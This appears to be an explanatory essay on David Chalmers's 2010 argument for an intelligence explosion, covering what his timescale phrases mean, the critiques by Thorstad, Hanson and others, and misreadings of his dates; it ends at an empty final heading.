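# When did David Chalmers say superintelligence would arrive? The 2010 singularity argument and misreadings of its timescale

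## What did Chalmers argue, and in which words?

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. In 2010 he published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In it he asks whether machines will overtake human intelligence and then keep going, how people might make that safe, and whether anyone could survive a transfer from brain to computer. He discusses dates mainly in the first part, mostly in a few short phrases in brackets.

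Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and its successors would design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Other writers use the term for accelerating technology in general, or for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, but Chalmers keeps to Good's sense throughout.

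Chalmers had been thinking about this since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI lab at Indiana University. An invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 prompted him to write about it. Wood, who attended, wrote the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009) that Chalmers was the star speaker and that his slides analysed Good's argument piece by piece. Chalmers then gave versions of the talk at several universities, at the West Point military academy and at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. In *Introduction* (2012), Awret recalls agreeing with Chalmers, at a party at the end of that conference, that the talk deserved a journal symposium. The commentaries filled two special issues, and Chalmers counted 26 of them in his response, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). About four endorsed a singularity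 wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright.

### The four lines

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, so "human-level AI" is a less ambiguous name for it today. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

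Chalmers first gives a bare version of the argument: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+ there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. It has no dates and no provisos. He then splits the first step in two and adds both:

1. "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." He calls this the equivalence premise, because it claims that machines will at least equal us.
2. "If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters)." This extension premise claims that whoever can build a machine at our level will shortly be able to build one above it.
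3. "If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters)." The amplification premise carries Good's idea: machines better than us at design will open up a very large gap.
4. "There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters)." This is the conclusion.

Chalmers used "before long" for human-level AI and "before too long" for superintelligence, or AI++. He defines "before too long" as one "before long" plus two "soon after"s, which allow time for getting from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++. Reporting his claim as "there will be AI++ before long" leaves out that time and so shortens his timetable.

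Chalmers never applies "before long" to AI++ in the paper. He uses it again in his supporting arguments for human-level AI and in the passage where he defines the phrases. He repeated the four lines unchanged in 2012. Awret also copied them exactly, but replaced the mouse with an ant when explaining AI++.

Leaving out "absent defeaters" distorts Chalmers's conclusion more than leaving out "too", because it makes a conditional claim look like an unconditional prediction.

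### Why believe the premises?

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. One relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be AI. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block had doubted that an emulation would have a mind, but Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He leaves open the possibility that something non-mechanical, which nobody can copy, helps to drive behaviour, though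 he sees little evidence for it.

The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2009 Chalmers also favoured artificial evolution as the practical route. Wood quotes him calling it "where my money is", and Richard Brown's *The Singularity and Simulation* reports the same preference from a later talk at the City University of New York.

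The symposium made Chalmers more cautious about the evolutionary argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any creature able to wonder how hard intelligence is to evolve must come from a place where it did evolve, so our own case may be weaker evidence than it seems. Arkady Plotnitsky worried that evolution depends on more complexity than anyone could reproduce in the time available. Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

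The extension premise rests on what Chalmers calls extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Programs, learning algorithms and simulated evolution look extendible, but biological reproduction does not, since, as Chalmers observes, better sex does not guarantee genius babies. Brain emulation does not look extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain.

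The argument Chalmers came to rely on most for human-level AI is about brain emulation, which does not by itself lead to greater than human intelligence. He answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large clusters, would greatly help in finding a method that does. He also thinks that if AI is possible at all, it should be possible through learning or evolution. Both claims are plausible. But if emulation did come first, "soon after" would depend on a further research success, which is harder to put a deadline on than routine improvement.

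Chalmers sets out his argument for the amplification premise most explicitly. He calls the first greater-than-human machine AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If each machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence. He bases this assumption on a "proportionality thesis", according to which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

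The argument depends heavily on that thesis. Suppose δ is a ratio and superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence, one of Chalmers's illustrative figures. With a steady gain of 10 percent per generation, the 49th generation reaches that level. If the gains instead shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, as in his example of diminishing returns, the machines never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

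Chalmers suspects that the returns would grow, if anything. He notes that even among humans, a modest difference in ability meant that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. The example is suggestive, but one gifted human is thin support for a rule meant to hold over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers knew this was the weak point. In his 2012 reply he wrote that his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Thorstad (2022) later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, including Chalmers's, rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

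A teacher in Chalmers's audience at Berkeley suggested a test case for Good's reasoning. If we taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could teach still better ones, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. As Chalmers says, it is far from clear that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who teach 10 percent better. He suggests that the brain's limits may bring diminishing returns. Defenders of Good's argument need some reason to think that machine design is different.

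Chalmers's formal version of the amplification argument also gives no timescale, and he points out that it omits "soon after". To restore the phrase, he needs the extra premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains, so that each later step is likely to take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnology accident or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to create such systems, or opposition to creating them. Most people might turn against the idea as the prospect drew closer, governments might suppress the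 research, or an AI+ might work out that a smarter successor was not in its interests and decline to build one.

Either kind could block any of the three steps. Chalmers thinks the motivational kind is more likely, though he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power might then get there first.

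The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York, thought that the proviso made the argument empty. By his account, when asked about defeaters, Chalmers named pretty much anything people or nature could do to get in the way of AI. Pigliucci objected that the argument then amounts to "X is true unless something proves it false".

In the published paper Chalmers rules out that reading. He writes that defining a defeater as "anything that would prevent a singularity" would make the conclusion "near-trivial". He counts only what he calls manifestation obstacles as defeaters, where the capacity exists but somebody or something prevents its use. This excludes structural and correlation obstacles. Structural obstacles are limits on capacity: intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, people cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or the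 gains shrink with each generation. With correlation obstacles, machines become ever better at programming, say, without becoming better at anything else we care about.

If the machines stalled at 21 percent above the starting point despite plentiful peace, money and enthusiasm, nothing would have kept anyone from doing what they were able to do, so no defeater would have occurred. There would still be no AI++, and Chalmers's conclusion would be false. The published argument is therefore not trivial, since its conclusion can be false.

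Part of Pigliucci's complaint holds, because it is hard in practice to distinguish lacking a capacity from failing to use it. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits might count as either. Disinclination is at least as open to interpretation. His deadline might pass without human-level AI after decades in which funders mostly spent their money elsewhere. A critic would then conclude that the problem was too hard, but a defender could answer that people never wanted it enough, call that a motivational defeater, and keep all three premises.

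The proviso also limits the argument's use as a forecast. Chalmers does not estimate the probability of a defeater. He holds that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude one, leaves the likelihood to be argued on other grounds, and says only that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any. To turn his conclusion into a probability that superintelligence will arrive, a reader has to supply separate odds for war, bans and second thoughts about building it.

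## How long is "before long"?

Right after the four lines of his argument, Chalmers stipulates what its time limits mean. They apply only if no defeater turns up. "Before long", the limit for human-level AI, means "within centuries", and "soon after", the limit for each later step, means "within decades". Together, these two determine "before too long", the limit for superintelligence.

Chalmers writes that "precise values for the timeframe variables are not too important", and he offers "within centuries" as something we "might stipulate". In 2012 he put "roughly" in front of "within centuries" and added that "tighter readings are also possible". The argument works the same way with other numbers. If human-level AI arrives at most L years from now, and each of the two later steps takes at most S years, then superintelligence arrives at most L + 2S years from now. Someone could set L to 30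 and S to 3, but would then have much bolder premises to defend. Chalmers cared more about whether the possibility deserved attention. He wrote that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now.

### Adding up the years

Chalmers never says how many centuries he means. For illustration, suppose that "centuries" means 200 or 300 years from 2010, and that each "soon after" means up to 50 years.

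| Latest date for | If "centuries" means 200 years | If "centuries" means 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2210 | 2310 |
| AI+ | 2260 | 2360 |
| AI++ (superintelligence) | 2310 | 2410 |

The figure of 50 years has some basis in the paper. Chalmers says his sum is still close enough to "within centuries" if we read the phrase loosely and allow "an extra century or so", and two 50-year steps add up to that century. With 20-year steps, the bottom row would show 2250 and 2350.

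Every date in the table is an upper bound. The claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2210 would be true whether it arrived in 2035 or 2209.

Chalmers came closest to giving his own number in 2012, when he estimated how long brain emulation might take. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century we would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its interactions with its environment. That gives human-level AI by about 2300. Two more steps of up to 50 years each would put superintelligence at 2400 at the latest. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science, but he thought they were reasonable.

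### Why centuries?

Chalmers chose a timescale of centuries rather than decades because he thought it made the prediction "conservative rather than radical" while keeping it close enough to the present to be interesting.

He was comparing himself with four earlier writers. By his account, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

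The list simplifies a little. Good wrote that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which is weaker than a flat prediction. Yudkowsky had abandoned his date before Chalmers cited it. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that the 1996 essay was labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work did not endorse the estimate. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk that July, Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 schedule as the most likely outcome barring catastrophe.

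The four dates are also for different events. Kurzweil's 2030 is for human-level AI, which makes it the only date on the list that can be compared directly with "before long". He expected the larger disruption only in the mid-2040s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an examination of his 2005 book. Vinge's 2030 is for machines already past the human level, so it should be compared with 2260 or 2360 in the table.

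The long time limit helped Chalmers answer a commentary by Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who argued from his knowledge of existing systems that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that this distance might count against human-level AI "within years and perhaps within decades", but did little to cast doubt on AI within centuries. Aleksander also held that designing a machine more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Extra time does not answer that objection, so Chalmers argued that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI before anyone understood how it worked, and that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation.

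Plotnitsky's worry about complexity applied to emulation as well as to evolution, since the brain may be too complex for us to emulate before long. Chalmers answered that he "was counting on the centuries time frame" to make his premises more plausible, and gave the calculation that ends in 2300. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested that sufficiently detailed emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical, but his argument did not require emulation that soon.

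More time helps only against objections about difficulty. According to Awret, Plotnitsky also denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. If intelligence depended on the detail that a simulation must leave out, allowing centuries instead of decades would not help. Chalmers therefore has to deny that intelligence depends on that detail. He does roughly this in 2012, when he says he sees little reason to think that the brain's intelligent processes are too complex to emulate within centuries.

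Such a long deadline also makes the claim difficult to test, because hardly anything that happens this century could show that "within centuries" was wrong. Nobody who read the paper in 2010 is likely to be alive when the deadline passes.

### What Chalmers himself expected

In a brief personal forecast in the 2010 paper, Chalmers writes that he would be surprised if there were human-level AI within the next three decades, or before about 2040. But he puts the probability that it will arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

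Suppose "surprised" means a 10 percent chance and "somewhere over one-half" means 55 percent, though Chalmers gives neither number. There is then a 45 percent chance that human-level AI arrives between 2040 and 2100, and a 45 percent chance that it arrives later or never. Other reasonable choices would also put a large share of the probability in those six decades, which end more than a century before the earliest deadline in the table. This is consistent, because someone who sets a deadline for an event may expect it to happen well before then.

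The 2012 estimate covers only one route to human-level AI, emulation, and deliberately assumes slow progress. Because the credence covers human-level AI by any route, the estimate doesn't push the forecast back to 2300.

Chalmers doubted the earlier dates mostly because of software. The history of AI suggested to him that finding the right algorithms was the biggest bottleneck, and he wrote that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". Yudkowsky had based his date of 2021 on hardware, using the computing speeds of the day and their doubling time to work out when computers would match an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. If Chalmers was right about the bottleneck, a computer that powerful would still have lacked the right program. Kurzweil's date relied on an estimate of when we could emulate a whole brain. Chalmers had the sense that most neuroscientists thought such estimates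 overoptimistic, though he cited no survey.

Later in the paper he adds that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. Many of those predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, and he thought their failure should make us revise our own expectations. He still judged that the balance of considerations distinctly favoured the view that AI will eventually be possible. He does not derive the figure for 2100 from anything more specific, so it is best taken as an informed philosopher's judgement.

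The forecast is only for human-level AI, and Chalmers gives no probability for superintelligence by any date. His sentence about 2100 also omits the words "absent defeaters". Read literally, the sentence gives odds that already allow for the chance that a war or a ban prevents human-level AI by then, but he may not have repeated the condition.

### Fast is different from soon

Chalmers measured "soon after" from the arrival of human-level AI, whenever that happens. He was much more cautious about that date than about what would follow. Computing products quickly become obsolete, so he expected AI+ to be "just around the corner" once there was AI. He thought "within years" would not be an unreasonable reading of "soon after", and noted that some people would say "within days" or less for the step from AI+ to AI++.

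The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could therefore be fast even if it happens late. His text would fit human-level AI in 2200 and superintelligence in 2205, but also human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2120.

His introduction gives an example of how fast the later steps might go. In it, a machine takes two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor, working at double speed, does the same job in one year, and the machine after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so infinitely many generations would be built within four years. Chalmers immediately adds that the laws of physics impose limits, and he does not rest his argument on the infinite series.

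The example does show how much the timescale depends on speed. If each of the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain took two years, and the machines never got any faster, the gain would take 98 years, which is hard to call "within decades". If they worked ten times as fast as people throughout, it would take just under ten years. "Soon after" may therefore depend mostly on the extra premise about fast hardware, which Chalmers adds almost in passing.

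Thorstad's objection concerns this part of the timetable. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, so his objection does not settle when they will. He doubts that intelligence would then grow as quickly, or for as long, as an explosion requires. Even steady exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, while doubling every two years achieves it in twenty. Only the faster rate would meet Chalmers's limit of decades.

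Thorstad expects a slowdown partly because of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Each of the two-year generations above would then take at least a fifth of a year, and all 49 would take at least 9.8 years. A bottleneck of that size rules out "within days" and the four-year series, but not "within decades".

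He also gives a stronger reason, that good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept improving chips only by using far more money and labour. If the design of intelligent machines goes the same way, each generation will bring a smaller gain or take longer to arrive.

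Chalmers's main evidence against this is the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that growth at one early point is no evidence that growth will continue. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than general intelligence. Both points seem right. They weaken the case for rapid progress to superintelligence, but Chalmers's forecast of human-level AI before 2100 does not depend on such progress.

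### Hanson's two objections

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers had allowed so much time that his conclusion was hardly news. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a blog post announcing his commentary for the symposium, Hanson wrote that he mostly complained that Chalmers had said little beyond what we should already have known. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture and technology kept adding to what civilisation could do as a whole. Hanson argued that if those trends continued for a few centuries, they would lead to superintelligence without Good's mechanism.

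Chalmers replied that this ignored the "crucial temporal element". Three points a decade for 300 years makes 90 points, which might lift people to the level of AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. By Hanson's account, our civilisation had needed about 100,000 years for an increase of that size, and Chalmers said that Hanson gave no argument that it could happen in a few centuries.

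That last remark is a little unfair, because Hanson had pointed out that growth itself had sped up in jumps. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and the world economy doubled about every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of similar size would mean doubling every few months or less, and he thought it might begin within a century or so. This is an argument for the speed-up, but not a strong one, because it relies on only two past jumps and concerns economic growth rather than machine intelligence.

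Chalmers's answer also limits how loosely "within centuries" can be read. His conclusion is interesting only if the deadline falls before ordinary growth would have produced the same result. If the limit were thousands of years, Hanson's complaint would be much harder to rebut.

Hanson also objected to the word "soon" itself. In a later post, *When Is "Soon"?*, he argued that it is often not enough to say something will happen soon, and that it is better to say what the timescale is short compared with. If a doctor told him he would soon die of cancer, he would care whether the disease would kill him before a cure was found or before he had raised his children. He might not mind the cancer progressing ten times faster if other processes went a hundred times faster.

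The point grew out of a disagreement about how to handle conflict between people and machines. Hanson had suggested using legal contracts, as older and younger generations do. Chalmers had replied that the difference in power would be enormous. People might have too little to offer an AI+, and an AI+ might have little incentive to respect human law. Hanson thought this made sense in a "foom" scenario, in which a single machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. He thought it made much less sense if the next 300 years instead brought as much change as the last 100,000, because each generation would then deal mostly with the generations just before and after it, whose power would be similar to its own.

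Chalmers did not answer this in the symposium, since Hanson was responding to his published reply. The criticism of "before long" seems correct, because we cannot tell from a number of centuries whether people will have time to adjust. The paper partly answers it with "soon after", which we can compare with a human lifetime. If each step takes a few years, a person who is forty when human-level AI arrives may live to see superintelligence, and contracts between neighbouring generations would offer little protection. If each step takes fifty years, three or four human generations pass along the way, and Hanson's gradual picture becomes believable. Chalmers stipulates "within decades", which allows both, but his reply about power differences needs something closer to the faster pace.

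## Who has misread the timescale, and how?

Readers have got Chalmers's timescale wrong in both directions. Massimo Pigliucci reported him as arguing that human-level AI was coming soon. Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who wrote one of the symposium commentaries, took him to mean that nobody now alive would see the singularity. Several others left out the time limits or the words "absent defeaters".

### "There will soon be AI"

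Pigliucci wrote his post in the autumn of 2009, the day after he heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York. IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, reposted it in 2014. In Pigliucci's version of the argument, there will soon be AI, soon after that a transition from AI to AI+, and soon after that another from AI+ to AI++, and therefore there will be AI++.

Pigliucci used "soon" for all three steps of the argument, but Chalmers uses it only for the second and third. He sums up the second premise, for example, as "AI will soon be extended to AI+". For the first step he writes "before long" and allows centuries, while he allows decades for each later step. Pigliucci's wording omits this difference, though he did keep the qualifier "absent defeaters" and noted that Chalmers attached it to every line.

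Pigliucci also wrote that the argument starts from the growth of computing power, a trend that "one can extrapolate to a near future explosion of intelligence". In the paper, Chalmers rejects that way of predicting when AI will arrive because he thought software was the bottleneck. When Pigliucci raised the matter after the talk, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but several of Pigliucci's colleagues said they had heard it more than once. Perhaps Chalmers used the word on stage as he does in the paper, about other people's estimates, and forgot because the method was not his own.

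The paper did not yet exist, so it would be unfair to call any of this a misreading of it. *David Chalmers* (2010), a post on a blog hostile to the idea of a singularity, quotes Chalmers's note announcing the paper the following spring. He described it as "a written version of the talk I gave at the Singularity Summit" and asked for feedback, since he was "still an amateur on these topics". Pigliucci heard a talk given between the Summit and the paper, and Chalmers may have worded the first premise differently there. Only a recording or the slides could show whether "soon" was Chalmers's word or Pigliucci's.

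The paraphrase may be unreliable, though. Pigliucci complains that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, but Wood lists a meaning for each in his report of the Summit talk. In *The Singularity, Again*, a philosophy blogger on first-name terms with Chalmers wrote that Pigliucci showed "a very poor grasp of the argument", and began by quoting the sentence about computing power.

The 2014 repost differs because it kept the original wording even though the paper had by then been in print for four years. Its readers could reasonably have taken "There will soon be AI" for Chalmers's published first premise.

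### Not in our lifetimes

Pigliucci's post ends with nearly the opposite claim, that Chalmers "doesn't think he will live long enough to actually see the Singularity happen". Pigliucci was explaining why Chalmers had said he hoped that a superintelligence might one day reconstruct him from brain scans, books and videos. Wood also reports that Chalmers discussed re-creating people who had died before the singularity.

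This fits the forecast in the paper. Chalmers was 43 at the time of the talk. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and superintelligence would come later still, so he could well have expected to die before it arrived. But that expectation was about his own lifetime, and much younger people in the audience might live to see it.

Prinz went further in his 2012 commentary by drawing a similar conclusion from the stipulated time limit itself. He took "within centuries" to mean that the singularity would not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. The phrase sets a latest date, but Prinz read it as an earliest one, which rules out most of this century.

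His version is also hard to reconcile with what Chalmers expected. A child born in 2012 who lives to 88 will be alive in 2100, by which time Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not. Chalmers gave no odds for superintelligence, so that child might see human-level AI but not superintelligence. But everyone now alive would miss superintelligence only if human-level AI came late in the century or the later steps were slow, and Chalmers did not commit himself to either.

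Chalmers did not correct Prinz in his reply. He answered a different argument, which Prinz had built on Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation. Prinz reasoned that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably already arisen and created many simulated worlds, including ours. They would destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved, as researchers do overnight, and would have little to fear from the simulations.

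His silence about lifetimes is therefore weak evidence that he accepted the reading. Prinz's argument did not depend on the date, because creators could destroy us before we reach AI++ no matter when we would reach it.

### What the summaries leave out

A third group of readers gave no date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the argument in its closing section on the future. It keeps the three premises and the conclusion but omits the time limits and "absent defeaters". In brackets, it instead specifies that humans create AI, AI creates AI+, and AI+ creates AI++. The conclusion is only that the singularity will occur, and the entry describes Chalmers as someone who "affirms the tidied-up version of the argument".

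Chalmers affirms a weaker claim. When Prinz suggested that disease, weapons or environmental destruction might wipe us out first, Chalmers wrote that he was "happy enough with the limited conclusion that absent defeaters there will be a singularity". The new brackets also change the second premise. In the paper, if people build an AI by an extendible method, they will be able to extend the method and get AI+. AI may help them, but the premise does not require it.

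The omission suits the entry, which goes on to discuss whether one class of machine can create a more powerful class at all. If it cannot, a few more centuries will not help. Chalmers's own bare version of the argument leaves out the same things. But the entry introduces the argument just after Hans Moravec's prediction that robots would "soon enough" exceed humans in all respects, and a conference question about human-level AI within 50 years. A student who first met Chalmers there could not tell from the entry that his own limit was centuries.

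A summary on the website Fully Human also drops the proviso and has Chalmers saying there is "no doubt" that the singularity will happen. In the paper he writes that he "will not try to give knockdown arguments", and in 2012 he repeated that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was even possible. Wood wrote of "the core argument for the inevitability of the technological singularity" when describing Good's argument, and Good did write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. A hasty reader could easily attribute the claim of inevitability to Chalmers.

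Two other reports of the Summit talk are vaguer about time. An attendee's blog post, *David Chalmers* (2009), summarises the premises as claims about possibility: we can create AI, AI can create AI+, and AI+ can create AI++. Such claims need no deadline or list of defeaters, but they are much weaker than those Chalmers later published. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) gives no date either. Its reporter wrote that evolving an AI in a simulated world "may take a while", and included one of the defeaters, that the first AI+ might decide against building a successor.

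A short online summary of Chalmers's paper, written to accompany a map of its argument, gets the timescale right in a sentence. It gives both limits, centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, and keeps his "might". Its only misleading detail is the paper's date, which it gives as 2016. A reader who counted "the next three decades" from then would move Chalmers's personal forecast from about 2040 to 2046.

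Hanson, who had little patience with the argument, also reported the limit correctly as "within centuries". Disagreeing with Chalmers did not require misquoting him.

### Why readers go wrong

None of these readers explained how they arrived at their wording, so any account of the causes is inference.

The most likely cause of the misreading is the phrase "before long", which ordinarily means "soon". In the paragraph after the argument, Chalmers defined it to cover a much longer period, but readers who remember the four-line argument may not remember the definition.

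Awret correctly explains "before too long" as "within centuries", but he later uses words that suggest a shorter timescale. A page after the definition, he writes that, according to Plotnitsky, the arguments for human-level AI fail to convince us "that we will have AI soon", whereas Chalmers wrote "before long" when describing the same commentary. Awret also presents Hanson's commentary as a case for concluding that human-level AI "is near", although Hanson was extrapolating over centuries. Awret was describing other contributors in these passages, and he never says that Chalmers expected AI soon. But he also mentions Marcus Hutter's belief that the singularity is near and Susan Blackmore's sympathy for a "singularity soon" scenario, so a reader who skipped the definition would probably conclude that the whole debate was about the next few decades.

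Readers may also have mistaken a claim about speed for a prediction of a date. The four-year series in Chalmers's introduction relies partly on a "speed explosion", in which machines of human intelligence design computers and every gain in speed brings the next one sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this idea in 1985.

The process starts only when machines reach human level, and nothing in it gives a date for that. Chalmers also treats the speed explosion as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. Pigliucci's account begins with the growth of computing power and ends with an explosion in the near future, so it seems to mix the two and leave out the starting condition. The Popular Science reporter kept the condition but exaggerated the pace, writing that the machines would start building smarter ones "the second" they became as smart as us, whereas Chalmers's published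 limit for that step is decades.

Another mistake is to treat a deadline as an estimate. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a collection of 65 public predictions about human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier converted each prediction in the original collection into a single "median" date. AI Impacts points out that on their measure "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might be 50 years apart, although the speakers probably did not mean to disagree by that much.

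AI Impacts used different rules. From each statement, it recorded the earliest date by which the speaker implied AI was more likely than not, the latest date by which they implied it was less likely than not, or both. These rules can also mislead, because someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000, even if their best guess would have been much earlier.

AI Impacts does not mention Chalmers on that page, but the choice of rule greatly affects the dates derived from his statements. Suppose "within centuries" means within 200 years of 2010. A rule that takes the halfway point gives 2110 for human-level AI, while the AI Impacts rule treats it as more likely than not from 2210. Applied to his personal forecast, that rule treats human-level AI as less likely than not by 2040 and more likely than not by 2100. Only 2040 and 2100 describe what he expected. Prinz's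 mistake amounts to treating the deadline as a date by which the event is still unlikely.

Finally, people may have assumed that Chalmers shared the dates of those he appeared with. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (July 2009) announced the two men together. One of Kurzweil's talks was on "The Ubiquity and Predictability of the Exponential Growth of Information Technology", which is closer than anything Chalmers published to the argument Pigliucci attacked. Pigliucci also attributed that argument to Chalmers and "other advocates of the possibility of a Singularity", as if they all made the same one. Futurists of the time did tend to name early dates. AI Impacts had collected predictions made since 2000 by six of them, and the median was 2030. The sample is tiny, but 2030 was also Kurzweil's date, and a listener who took Chalmers for another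 futurist would have expected a similar date from him.

The association is probably the weakest of these explanations. It could explain a date that is too early, but not why Prinz erred in the other direction.

### How common is the misreading?

Among the examples here, one clearly puts human-level AI too early and one puts the singularity too late. More of them leave out the time limit than change it. The examples are too few and too unsystematic to show how common these errors are among readers in general. Anyone who searches for misreadings will find some, and accurate summaries attract less attention.

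Chalmers's reply to the 26 commentaries does not settle the question either. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller gains in intelligence would reach a limit, Chalmers pointed out that he had overlooked a definition that requires a minimum gain at each step. Chalmers did not complain generally that commentators had misunderstood "within centuries", which might suggest that few of them had. But he let Prinz's version pass without comment, and he may have let others pass too.

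A proper estimate would need a random sample of works that cite the paper, with a record of what each says about dates. It would also have to count works that give no date separately from those that give a wrong one, since the Stanford entry and Pigliucci's post leave people with quite different impressions.

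## How do Chalmers's dates look in December 2026?

None of Chalmers's dates has passed. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, which is more than thirteen years away, and he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His limit of "within centuries" runs until 2210 even if "centuries" means only two. All three claims could be settled early if human-level AI arrives, so any judgment of their accuracy now depends heavily on whether it already has.

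Two of the four rival dates Chalmers listed have passed. Nobody had built Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the singularity Yudkowsky once predicted for 2021 didn't happen. Good had given only better-than-even odds, which one miss doesn't show to be unreasonable. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence ends in 2030, which is also Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Both predictions look far more plausible now than they did in 2010.

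Kurzweil based his prediction on an estimate of when we could emulate a whole brain. The strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on data, not copied from a brain, so if he turns out to be right, it may be for a different reason.

Chalmers's main reason for doubting the early dates, the lack of the right algorithms, has also weakened. In June 2026 he discussed the history of neural networks with the journalist Chris Hayes in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Why Is This Happening?*. He said the network that surpassed every other system at classifying images in 2012 had much the same architecture as older ones, and "the big difference was computational power". If so, an important part of the software already existed when he wrote the paper, but it needed faster computers. He also described newer training methods, which reward a system for helpful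 answers or for correct mathematics and code, so better hardware doesn't explain all of the progress. And Yudkowsky, who extrapolated from hardware, arrived at a date that was too early.

### Does human-level AI already exist?

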